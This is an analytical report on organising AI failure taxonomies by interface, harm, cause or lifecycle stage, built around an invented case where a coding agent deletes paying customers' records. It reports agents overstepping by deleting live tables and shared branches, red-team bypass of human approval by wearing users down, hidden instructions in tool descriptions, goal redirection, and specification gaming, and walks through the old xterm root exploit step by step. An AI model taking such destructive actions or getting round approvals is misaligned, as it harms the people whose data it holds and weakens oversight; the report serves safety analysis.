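# Organizing AI failure modes by interface rather than by harm or cause

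## Terms and an example system

A failure list sets out the ways a system can go wrong. Engineers write one before releasing a product so that they know what to test and guard against. Researchers publish such lists as taxonomies, which are classifications with stated rules for putting each item in a class. A list's framing is the attribute its author sorts by. For an AI system, the four main options are the harm that follows, the cause, the stage of the system's life at which the defect arose, and the interface at which things went wrong. An interface is a place where information, instructions, authority or effects pass between two parts of a system, or between the system and people or the world.

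In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier taxonomies and found that they locate failure in different places. Some classify failures by the structure of a person's action, others by whether a product works as advertised, by the resulting harm, or by a stage of the life cycle. Entries in one taxonomy can't be converted into entries in another, because a harm and an error are different kinds of thing.

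The interface framing combines ideas from several fields and has no single founder. Most of its vocabulary comes from dependability theory, the study of when a computing system deserves trust. The framing also draws on studies of software faults, the hazard analysis that engineers do for chemical plants and aircraft, and recent work on AI agents.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as anything that interacts with other systems, and a system's boundary as the line between it and those other systems. A system is made up of components, each of which is also a system with its own boundary and users. A user can be a person or another program that receives the system's results. The service is the system's behaviour as the user perceives it, and the service interface is the part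 of the boundary where the system delivers that service.

A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

A failure is, by definition, visible at the boundary where a service is delivered. If a program stores a wrong price and then overwrites it before anyone asks for it, the wrong price is an error but not a failure.

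Faults, errors and failures form a chain. A fault lies dormant until some input activates it, and then it produces an error. The error spreads inside the component as one wrong value causes another, and the component fails when the error reaches its service interface. This failure is an external fault for whatever receives the component's service. It produces an error there, and the chain repeats. The chain may also stop before it reaches the system's outer boundary, in which case a component has failed but the system as a whole has not.

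The theoretical case for sorting by interface is that a fault's effects must cross an interface before they cause harm, wherever the fault begins and whatever the harm is. This argument rests on definitions, so it cannot establish whether an analyst who examines interfaces will find more than one who looks elsewhere.

A failure mode is a recognizable way in which a system or one of its parts can fail. Avižienis and colleagues separate failures of content (the wrong thing arrives) from failures of timing (it arrives early, late or never), and failures that set off a warning from those that do not. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, apply this scheme to the point where an AI agent calls an outside tool. A tool server that returns a wrong value has failed, and for the agent that failure is an external fault. They used a language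 model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from public tool-server projects, and identified 10,393 cases in which the tool returned an explicit error message, 1,939 in which the output was well formed but wrong, and 1,217 in which nothing came back. These counts of reports don't give a failure rate, but they do show that a fair number of tool failures look like ordinary answers to the agent.

Avižienis and colleagues define failure against the system's function, meaning what people intend the system to do, so a system can follow its written specification exactly and still fail. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms to agents built on large language models and defines failure more neatly, as a violation of the service specification. That specification includes the conditions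 that must stay true during the task and the actions the agent may take. This definition works if somebody has written the conditions down, but a person who types a one-line request has not done so.

### Hazards and harms

Harm is damage to people, property, institutions or the environment that follows from a failure or a misuse. A hazard precedes harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines it as a state of the system that will lead to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough. In its example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which the plant's engineers don't control.

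A hazard can exist for years without leading to harm or even a failure. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes such a case from an operational review. Three developers on one team had switched off human approval of each command, and their coding agents could reach production databases. Two of the agents issued commands to delete whole tables on live systems. Both were temporary tables that the developers had created and planned to rebuild, so nobody lost anything, and the organization did not treat the events as security incidents. Under the same conditions, a different task could have caused a disaster.

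### A coding agent

The running example is a coding agent, a program that takes requests in plain language and carries them out on a company's computers. Its language model turns text into text and cannot run anything itself. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its prompts, reads its outputs, runs its tools and manages its context (the text the model works from at a given moment). The two tools are a shell, which runs typed commands, and a connection to the company's database. A memory store keeps notes from one session to the next. A helper agent can take over part of a job. The example also includes a user, who makes requests and approves risky commands, and a developer, who trained the model beforehand.

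*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how such a system runs, using OpenAI's Codex as the example. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this prompt to the model. The model returns either a request for a tool call or a final message to the user. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message. Because the prompt grows with every round, the harness must at some point replace the history with a shorter version, and anything that version omits is no longer available to the model.

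The design is typical. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents, from a 100-line research program to a million-line product, and finds the same seven subsystems around the loop, including tools and memory, though some designs deliberately leave one out. Helper agents are common enough that *Beyond the Model* (2026) treats them as a standard component that can divide a task better but requires more communication.

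The approving user is the part of the example closest to going out of date. Since August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code has by default, on several of its plans, sent risky actions to an automated classifier instead of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) attributes the change to users approving 97% of the requests they see. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a plainly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code, but the gap is still very large. The example keeps a human approver because it involves a high-stakes change to a live system, for which Anthropic still recommends personal review.

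### The "clean up" failure

In an invented example, a user types "clean up the test data". The memory store holds a note, several months old, that accounts whose names end in "demo" are test accounts. The note was true when the agent saved it, but the sales team has since turned some demo accounts into paying customers. The harness puts the note into the prompt, and the model writes a command that deletes every record belonging to a demo account. The harness treats deletion as risky, so it shows the user the command and waits for approval. The approval box doesn't show how many records the command will delete or that it will run on the live database. The user has already approved forty commands that day and approves this one. The database deletes the records, including those of paying customers, and returns a success message. The agent then reports that the test data is gone.

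This example is plausible. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examines which changes to the wording of harmless requests led computer-using agents to do damage. One cluster of 31 changes (35.6%) consisted of phrases that ask for a tidy end result, such as "clean up" and "don't leave extras". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an agent asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete branches on a shared server.

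The loss of paying customers' records is a failure even though the user approved the command. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful outcomes from coding agents, counts an outcome as unintended if it meets four criteria: the user did not explicitly request it, a careful and competent agent could have done the task without it, it breaks a normal expectation of safety or context, and it came about through a plausible over-reading of the request or an excessive use of delegated control. The loss of the records meets all four.

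In the chain's terms, the outdated note is a fault that stays dormant until the harness fetches it. The memory store then fails in a small way by delivering wrong content. That content is an external fault for the model, and the model's command is a failure at its own boundary. The agent as a whole has not yet failed. If the user had refused, everything up to that point would have been an error inside the system. The system fails when it deletes the live records. The amount of harm depends on whether there is a recent backup. The hazard had existed since someone gave the agent permission to delete live records with so few safeguards.

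Each framing files this one event differently.

| Framing | Where the event goes | Remedy that suggests itself |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Loss of customer data | Keep backups and practise restoring them |
| Cause | The model acted on a vague request and an old note | Train the model to ask before it deletes |
| Lifecycle stage | Deployment, when an administrator gave the agent delete rights on live data | Review access rights before launch |
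| Interface | The approval box, between harness and user | Show the record count and the name of the live database |

All four remedies are sensible and none implies the others. Backups would help just as much after a fire, because they restore lost data whatever the cause, but they don't make the deletion less likely. Other entries were also possible. Someone sorting by interface could have picked the crossing from the memory store to the harness, and would then have recommended a date on every note. Without a rule for such ties, two careful people using the same framing can produce different lists.

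Leveson and Thomas describe a real case in which the choice of repair depended on where people looked for the problem. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. Treating this as a component problem would lead to stronger pedals or better-trained pilots. But a real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, and the simulator's software did not reproduce the dip. Without that signal, pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to, so the best repair was to the software.

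The cause of a failure can be a weak guide to its remedy. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it takes more initiative than the user would approve, it misjudges what the action will affect, an attacker has planted instructions in something it reads, or it pursues a goal of its own. The defence in all four cases is to block the action at an interface. But improving that block takes some understanding of why agents overstep. An earlier version of the classifier that does the blocking let through 17% of 52 real cases of excess initiative. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user's words authorized it.

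### Three uses of a failure list

People want a failure list for three purposes, and a list that serves one can be poor at another.

One purpose of a taxonomy is to record what happened. Wang, Zhu and colleagues built theirs for this purpose, deriving 12 failure modes from 695 public incidents. They excluded 52 candidate cases because the agent had caused no failure or harm. That rule is right for a record, and it would also have excluded the two deleted scratch tables. They then checked a sample of 280 incidents that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged, all of which fitted the existing modes. This is decent evidence that the list covers the failures that get into public repositories, but not that it covers failures nobody reported.

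Another purpose is to assign responsibility. After the "clean up" failure, the company may need to know whether the user, the administrator or the developer is responsible, and there may be a fair answer. But asking who is responsible limits which failures can be found. Wang, Wen and colleagues re-examined a public collection of failed runs by teams of AI agents, in which human labels name the agent at fault. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the collection, a content filter at the model's provider had crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The label names an agent in all 25 cases, and in 21 of them it is not the agent that crashed. The named agents may well have made mistakes earlier in the run, but labels that only name an agent or describe its symptoms cannot record a failure of the harness. This finding comes from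 a plain text search of the logs, so it does not depend on anyone's judgment about blame.

The remaining purpose is to find failures that have not happened yet. Leveson and Thomas use one technique to investigate accidents and another, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), while the design can still change. They use STPA to look for unsafe commands and missing feedback in a diagram of who controls what. Finding failures in advance is the main test of a framing here, because someone who must approve a system before release has no incidents from that system to sort and nobody yet to blame. "Loss of customer data" would have been on any sensible list of harms before the deletion, but it would not have led anyone to look at the approval box.

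## Checking whether a classification works

The "clean up" failure fits more than one interface, and when a classification leaves such ties open, its counts depend on who did the counting. A reader can put a taxonomy to five tests before relying on it:

- Its author states the unit of classification, meaning what counts as one item. An incident, a fault in the code and a single wrong message are different units, and one incident can contain several wrong messages.
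- It comes with a decision procedure, a fixed series of questions that leads from a description of an item to a class.
- Each item fits exactly one class.
- It has room for items nobody has seen yet. A class called "other" technically provides this, but if a third of new items land there, the taxonomy isn't much use.
- People who work separately put the same item in the same class.

Authors often skip such tests. Kaplan, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing an Evaluation Method for Taxonomies*, cite a survey of software engineering taxonomies in which about a third had no validation and another 46% had only an illustration of their use. Some checks are easy. Kaplan and colleagues give the example of a mug taxonomy with separate classes for espresso, coffee and tea. A cup described as "suitable for hot drinks" fits all three classes, so perhaps they should be merged. No class covers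 a cup's closable lid, which suggests that one may be missing.

### The xterm log-file flaw

The "one class per item" test is harder to pass than it looks. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) examined three schemes for classifying security flaws and found that all three fail it. Two of them, Protection Analysis and RISOS, came from 1970s projects on operating system security, and the third was Taimur Aslam's newer scheme for Unix faults. Bishop and Bailey wanted a system like the one biologists use, which always puts two animals of the same species in the same place. They showed that each of two well-known flaws could go in several classes of every scheme.

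One of the flaws was in xterm, a program that provides a text terminal in a window on Unix computers. CIAC's *xterm Logfile Vulnerability* (1993), a bulletin from the US Department of Energy, warned that local users could exploit xterm's logging feature to gain root access, which is complete control of the machine. The attack goes as follows:

1. Xterm runs with root's powers, whoever starts it.
2. The attacker asks xterm to log the session to a file and names a harmless file of their own.
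3. The operating system lets root write to any file, so xterm has to check for itself whether this user may write to the named one. The check succeeds.
4. Before xterm opens the file, the attacker deletes it and creates a link with the same name that points to the system's password file.
5. Xterm opens the name it has just checked. The name now leads to the password file, and root may write there.
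6. Whatever the attacker types goes into the password file, including a line that creates a new account with root's powers.

Everyone can agree on these steps and still disagree about the class. Under Protection Analysis, the flaw has at least five possible homes.

| Point of view | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Xterm | Improper change | The name came to mean a different file between the check and the opening |
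| The attacker's program | Improper deletion | It could delete a file that another program was about to use |
| The operating system | Improper indivisibility | Checking and opening should have been a single step that nothing could interrupt |
| The operating system, with the whole directory as one object | Improper sequencing | One program wrote to the directory while another was reading it |
| The attacker's program, at the level of overall design | Improper choice of initial protection domain | It should never have had access to the directory that held the log file |

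The first three rows differ only in point of view. The last two also raise the level of abstraction by describing the same events in less detail. If the directory is treated as one object, deleting a file in it is a write and looking up a name is a read, so the flaw lies in the order of the two operations.

None of the five answers is a mistake. RISOS has the same problem. The flaw is a serialization error (a failure to do things in a safe order) for xterm, a logic error for the attacker's program and an authorization failure for the operating system. Aslam's scheme even came with a list of questions for choosing a class, but the answers depend on whose actions the classifier has in mind. A decision procedure doesn't settle the class unless it specifies the point of view. Bishop still used the xterm flaw to compare classification schemes in UC Davis' *Lecture 17* (2025).

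### Which side names the failure

A failure at an interface always has at least two sides, so anyone who sorts failures by interface should expect the xterm problem. In the "clean up" example, the failure from the harness's side was that the approval box left out the number of records. From the user's side, it was that somebody approved a command without checking it. From the database's side, there was no failure, because the command was valid and came from an account with permission to delete.

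Dependability theory places a failure with the part that delivers the service, which suggests a reasonable rule of naming each failure after the sending side. Under this rule, showing the user an approval box without a record count is a failure by the harness. The user's careless approval is a separate failure by the user, at the same interface but in the opposite direction.

This rule works only if each crossing is classified separately. If the whole incident is classified at once, someone has to choose between the outdated note, the command, the approval box, the approval and the agent's final report. Always choosing the earliest wrong crossing would be consistent, but it would file this incident under the memory store and leave out the approval box. Recording every wrong crossing and linking the records to one incident keeps both. This takes more work, and readers must remember to count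 the five records as one incident.

The classification also needs a rule for how detailed the diagram should be. A tool call that is one crossing on a coarse diagram may be several on a detailed one, so two people can't compare their lists until they agree on the diagram. The sending-side rule is only a convention for filing failures. The sender may not be to blame, and the best repair may be elsewhere.

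### Several attributes instead of one tree

The main reply to Bishop and Bailey is to record several independent attributes of each item rather than look for its one correct class. A library catalogue does this when it lists a book's author, subject and date. Many taxonomies are instead trees, which place each item on a single branch.

In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions. Each dimension has at least two characteristics, and every item has exactly one characteristic from each dimension. The rule of one class per item therefore applies to each dimension separately.

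IBM put the idea into practice in the early 1990s. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) describes a scheme, ODC, in which programmers record a few facts about each defect (fault). "Orthogonal" means that the classes don't overlap. The programmer who fixes a defect assigns it one of eight types, based on what the fix changed, and notes whether something was missing or incorrect.

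| Defect type | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Function | A major capability or a major interface, to users, other products or hardware; the fix needs a formal design change |
| Interface | The way components, modules or device drivers interact, for instance through calls and parameters |
| Checking | Validation of data before the program uses it |
| Assignment | A few lines of code, such as those that set a starting value |
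| Timing/serialization | Management of shared or real-time resources |
| Algorithm | The correctness or efficiency of a procedure, with no design change needed |
| Build/package/merge | Libraries, version control or the management of changes |
| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes |

"Interface" has a much narrower meaning in ODC than in the framing this report examines. Under ODC, a missing record count in the approval box would probably be a function defect, because fixing it changes what the product shows its users. ODC's count of interface defects is therefore too low to use as a count of failures at interfaces.

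Chillarege and colleagues tie the type to the fix because a programmer who has just made a repair knows what it involved. By contrast, they regard asking programmers where in development a defect entered as a good opinion survey but not a measurement. Tying the type to the fix largely solves the problem of viewpoint, but it makes the type depend on which fix the programmer chooses. If a programmer repairs xterm by merging the check and the opening into one step, the type is timing/serialization. If another redesigns xterm so that it opens log files without root's powers, the type is arguably function. Nobody can record the type before there is a fix, which makes the attribute awkward for failures that haven't happened yet.

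IBM also used defect types to judge which stage of development had gone wrong. In one component, function defects grew to almost half of the total by the last period of testing, which suggested a weak design. This inference is less reliable than the classification itself. *Defect Classification and Defect Types Revisited* reports the criticism that the link between defect types and project phases is still an open question, and that the mix of types also depends on the company's processes and maturity.

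ODC's other main attribute is the trigger, the condition that allowed a defect to surface, such as a heavy workload, recovery from an error or a new hardware platform. Testers can use triggers to see which conditions they neglected. When researchers classified customer-reported defects that had corrupted main storage in the MVS operating system, the dominant trigger was boundary conditions, meaning values at the edge of the permitted range. Timing accounted for only 12.4% of the defects, although IBM staff commonly believed it triggered most of them. That belief would have favored testing on many hardware configurations, but reading the code for boundary conditions was a better use of the money.

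Combining two attributes can also expose a gap. One IBM product interacted heavily with other products, yet reviewers checking its design for compatibility with them had found no interface defects. Either the design was excellent or the review was poor. The managers found that the review team had no experience across products and ordered a second review. Chillarege and colleagues don't say how many defects it found, so the case shows only that an empty combination can lead managers to look in the right place.

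Nickerson and colleagues choose attributes by starting with the people who will use the taxonomy and what they want from it. A buyer who cares about processing power needs computers sorted by processor and memory, while one who cares about everyday use needs them sorted by attributes such as how many programs can run at once. This purpose determines the meta-characteristic, their term for a general property from which every attribute must follow. The taxonomy's designer then alternates between examining real items and reasoning about what else could differ, until the taxonomy meets stopping conditions chosen at the start.

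Under one of the available conditions, every class must contain at least one known item, and the author must remove any class that has none. This is sensible for a record of incidents, but in a list of possible failures written before release, it would remove the classes of failure that nobody has observed yet. Authors may choose their own conditions, so they can leave this one out.

Nickerson and colleagues welcome combinations of attributes that no item in the classification has, because they hint at new items. They begin a taxonomy of mobile applications with voice calls, messaging and television, and sort them by whether the user interacts in real time and whether information flows one way or both ways. The three applications leave one of the four combinations empty. An application there would send information one way and make it available whenever the user wants it, which describes a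 podcast fairly well.

A single record of the "clean up" failure can have separate attributes for the crossing (harness to user), what was wrong with it (missing information), the lifecycle stage (design of the harness) and the harm (loss of customer data). An analyst can therefore use all four framings to record a failure, but still has to start with one of them when searching for failures. That choice matters because a list of harms prompts different questions from a list of crossings.

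Adding attributes quickly produces too many combinations to examine. Four attributes with eight values each give 4,096. Each attribute also still needs rules for choosing its value. If one of them is "kind of flaw", xterm still has five possible values. Bishop, in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, went further and broke each vulnerability into small "primitive conditions" that must all hold. For xterm these would include a program with root's powers, a gap between check and use, and an attacker who can change what a name refers to during the gap. He hypothesized that removing such conditions would prevent undiscovered flaws. A list of these conditions is closer to what a release reviewer needs than a class name is.

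### Measuring agreement

Whether people apply a taxonomy consistently is a question for an experiment. Two people classify the same items separately, and a researcher counts how often they agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 100 failures into two classes, agree on 80, and each use both classes equally often. By chance they would both choose the first class 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both choose the second 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means they achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance. If each had instead put 90 of the failures in the same class, chance agreement would have been 0.82, and the same 80 matches would give a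 kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications* (El Emam and Wieczorek, 1998) treats values below 0.4 as inadequate, above 0.6 as good and above 0.75 as excellent. These cut-offs are conventions, and some researchers insist on 0.80.

El Emam and Wieczorek tested a scheme adapted from ODC during real code inspections at a German company. Two pairs of inspectors, drawn from three people, reached kappas of 0.66 and 0.82. The pair with the lower kappa had trouble telling "data" defects from "assignment" defects, and merging those two classes raised its kappa to 0.73. Merging classes to get a better score removes a distinction that someone may need.

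Results with novices are worse. Falessi and Cantone (2006), in *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, gave 112 students six hours of training and asked them to classify 24 short pieces of code, each with one planted defect. On average, 69% of the students chose the most popular type for a defect. The figure was 54% for interface defects, and students often confused "interface" with "relationship", a type that IBM had added since 1992. Falessi and Cantone warn against ranking the types by these figures, because the students had seen more examples of some defects than of others. The average was 54% for kinds of defect that the training had left out and 89% for kinds it had covered at least twice.

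Other researchers have seen the same effect of training. In *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (2019), two raters began with a kappa close to 0, reached 0.82 after a session to clarify what the labels meant, and later passed 0.90. A published kappa therefore depends on the raters and their training as well as the scheme, so someone who downloads only the list of classes shouldn't expect the same score.

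Agreement also varies between attributes of a single scheme. ODC includes an attribute for a defect's impact on the customer, such as reduced security or usability. Shape of Code's *Classification of code updates* (2026) analyses two sets of defect reports that five people had sorted by impact, and finds kappas of only about 0.26 to 0.33, using a version of the statistic for more than two raters. These raters were probably outsiders with only the text of each report, while El Emam and Wieczorek's inspectors knew the code, so the low kappas may not mean that people agree less about effects than about faults. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026) offers a fairer comparison, because a senior manager reclassified 55 defects from an industrial project. Kappa was 0.84 for the type of failure and 0.76 for its origin, a small gap for a sample of that size, and most disagreements were between neighbouring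 classes. Still, researchers should report agreement for each attribute, because a good average can hide poor agreement on one of them.

High agreement does not show that a taxonomy helps anyone find new failures, because kappa only measures agreement on items already found. Two people who sort incidents by whether they happened on a weekday or a weekend will agree perfectly and learn nothing about what else could go wrong. Checking their answers against an expert's doesn't show it either, since the expert is classifying the same known items.

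In El Emam and Wieczorek's inspections, the inspectors mostly agreed on how to classify a defect once both had found it, but they often didn't find the same defects. The kappas cover only the defects that both inspectors in a pair had found independently, which were less than a quarter of the total for each pair (99 of 432 and 41 of 173).

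## Starting from harms, causes or lifecycle stages

Someone listing possible failures before release also needs a way to find new ones, which agreement on known failures doesn't provide. Each framing offers a question to start from. An analyst who starts from harms asks which outcomes would be unacceptable, and one who starts from causes asks what could make the system misbehave. An analyst who starts from lifecycle stages asks what could go wrong at each step of building and running the system.

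### Working backwards from harms

An analyst who starts from harms picks an unacceptable outcome and asks what would have to be true for it to happen. Engineers often draw the answers as a fault tree, with the outcome at the top and the conditions below it joined by "and" if all are necessary or "or" if any one is enough.

For the coding agent, the top of the tree could be "the company permanently loses customer records". That happens only if a command deletes live records, nothing stops the command, and no recent backup exists. Each condition has its own branches. The command could come from an outdated note, a misread request, an attacker's planted instruction or a helper agent that misunderstood its part of the job. It could go unstopped because the user approved it, someone had switched approval off, or the harness didn't recognize it as a deletion. STPA also starts from losses, but then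 turns to a diagram of who controls what.

Published taxonomies supply outcomes that can serve as top-level categories. The largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI Risk Repository* as a living database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents. Its domain taxonomy sorts these risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains (shortened) |
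|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Mass disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
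| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Goals in conflict with human goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

The main benefit is breadth. The average document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains and the broadest covers 20, so a team that adopts a single published list will probably start with large gaps. Multi-agent risks, which matter to anyone whose agent uses helpers, appear in 7% of the frameworks. These figures measure which risks authors chose to write about, not how often those risks occur.

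The "clean up" failure doesn't fit the domain taxonomy well. The privacy subdomain covers leaked data, not destroyed data, and the security subdomain covers vulnerabilities that somebody exploits. The closest matches are "lack of capability or robustness" and "overreliance", neither of which is a harm.

The harms taxonomy from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, handles the case better. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) groups 69 specific harms into nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. The lost records are plainly a financial and business harm. One incident can have several harms, each marked as actual or potential, so a near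 miss can be included too.

Neither research team has yet shown that outsiders can apply its taxonomy consistently. Abercrombie and colleagues collected over 1,000 classifications of 39 incidents and revised unclear definitions as they went, but everyone who classified the incidents belonged to the team that wrote the taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues haven't run a formal test with independent users.

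Regulators also work from outcomes. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) helps developers of the most capable models comply with the EU AI Act. It tells them to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) explains that a systemic risk under the Act threatens, for example, public health or fundamental rights, and that its harms can spread quickly among the companies and people who depend on a model. Developers must also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios of how each risk could come about. A few deleted customer accounts would be far too small a harm to belong on the Code's list. Loss of control is strictly a hazard rather than a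 harm, since the damage depends on what the model does next.

### Many routes to one harm

The usual objection to a list of harms is that one harm can come about in many ways, so the entry doesn't show a designer where to act. The fault tree for the lost records supports this objection. Its branches came from knowing that the agent has a memory store, an approval box and a helper, not from the words "loss of customer records". An analyst who didn't know about the memory store would list the same harm but never trace it to the outdated note.

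Abercrombie and colleagues leave out causes so that the general public can use the taxonomy and so that it doesn't depend on any one technology. The same nine types cover a chatbot and a face recognition system. This helps a journalist compare incidents, but it also means the list contains nothing specific to any particular design under review. Wang, Zhu and colleagues make a related complaint that methods for imagining harms in advance give practitioners a careful procedure but no documented failures to avoid.

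A defender of harm lists can reply that a team can decide what to fix first only by looking at harms. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and an interface has no severity of its own. The missing record count in the approval box matters much more if the agent works on customer accounts than if it works on scratch tables. Abercrombie and colleagues recommend their taxonomy for setting priorities because it also covers harm to individuals, society and the environment, which a company counting only its own losses would leave out.

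This reply is correct about severity, but headings alone don't show how severe a harm is. Slattery and colleagues did not record the likelihood or severity of the risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, collects that information separately. It has surveyed experts on which risks would cause the worst harm, and its *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported incidents on 13 kinds of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. Because the tracker rates incidents one at a time, it misses harm that builds up across many events, such as lost jobs. A team can add severity scores to its list of harms, but it still has to go back to the design to find repairs.

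Harm lists cover one group of problems that no list of failures can. Running a data centre uses energy and damages the environment even if every component works correctly. Gipiškis and colleagues call such effects negative externalities. An analyst who looks only for wrong messages at interfaces will miss these effects, because they involve no wrong messages. Harm taxonomies can omit them too. Abercrombie and colleagues compared nine, including their own, and only four covered environmental harm.

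### Microsoft's list of agent failures

Microsoft's taxonomy uses harms in its headings, but most of its entries describe routes to harm. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, places 27 failure modes in a two-by-two grid. The columns separate security failures, in which the system loses confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. The rows separate failures unique to agents from those that other AI systems share. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents the list as a tool for security professionals and machine learning engineers.

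An entry such as "memory poisoning" or "human-in-the-loop bypass" (getting an action past the person who should approve it) is a route of attack, not a harm. This follows from how Bryan and colleagues built the list. They interviewed agent developers, tested real systems and reviewed designs for threats, looking for failures around five abilities: acting autonomously, observing the environment, changing it, remembering and collaborating. They describe eight effects separately, including denial of service and loss of user trust.

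The "clean up" failure fits at least three entries: "misinterpretation of instructions" and "insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent" in the safety column, and "incorrect permissions" in the security column. So the list fails the "one class per item" test, but each entry suggests something to change.

A second edition followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports on a year in which the company's red team, whose job is to attack its own side's systems, tested deployed agents. The tests confirmed some of the earlier predictions, contradicted others and turned up failures that nobody had anticipated. Microsoft added seven modes:

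- harmful components from outside suppliers, such as tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions
- instructions that look like part of the task but redirect the agent's goal
- agents that claim more authority than they have
- misleading content on a screen that an agent reads
- early inputs that bias the rest of a session
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of the system's internal design

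All the additions except the redirected goal are named after something that passes between parts of the system or between the system and outsiders. This is weak evidence for the interface framing, because a red team must get in from outside and so mostly finds failures at interfaces. Some additions also reflect new products, such as agents that operate a graphical screen, which moved from research into production between the two editions.

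Human-in-the-loop bypass, the failure mode that the red team exploited most consistently, was already on the 2025 list. One method was to wear users down with requests, much like the forty approvals that preceded the deletion in the "clean up" example. Microsoft now recommends that approval prompts summarize the actual tool call instead of repeating the agent's description of it, and that actions that are hard to reverse require stricter approval. Neither recommendation follows from the column heading, "security".

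### Starting from causes

An analyst who starts from causes asks who or what could bring about a bad outcome, and why, and produces a list of actors, motives and defects. The MIT repository has a causal taxonomy with three attributes alongside its domains. Slattery and colleagues could classify 1,480 of the 1,725 risks with the causal taxonomy.

| Attribute | Question | Share of classified risks |
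|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | Was the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% |
| Timing | Does the risk occur before or after deployment? | Before 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

"Other" covers risks that arise from people and AI together or across both periods, and risks that the original document described too vaguely to classify.

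Three attributes with three values each give 27 combinations, which an analyst can use as prompts. A useful one is "AI, intentional, before deployment", where the analyst considers whether a model could do damage on purpose while its developer is still training or testing it. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to deployed systems may hide threats that arise during development, although they don't know what share of risks should fall in that stage.

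Classifying failures by intent also helps people choose remedies. Gipiškis and colleagues suggest countering deliberate misuse with usage policies and customer identity checks, and malfunctions with evaluations, guardrails and gradual release. But these categories are too broad to show what to repair in a particular system. The "clean up" failure is "other, unintentional, after deployment", because the agent wrote the command, the user approved it and neither expected to lose paying customers. A hospital's misread AI diagnosis could have the same three values.

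### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has more precise causal categories. Outer misalignment means that the training objective does not capture what the developer wants. Inner misalignment means that the trained model pursues a goal that differs from the training objective. Researchers introduced this distinction for models that do their own search for ways to reach a goal, which is an assumption about how the model works inside.

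*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a similar pair of causes without that assumption. In specification gaming, the system exploits an unforeseen flaw in the designers' specification. In goal misgeneralization, the specification is correct, but the system learns a different goal that also scores well during training.

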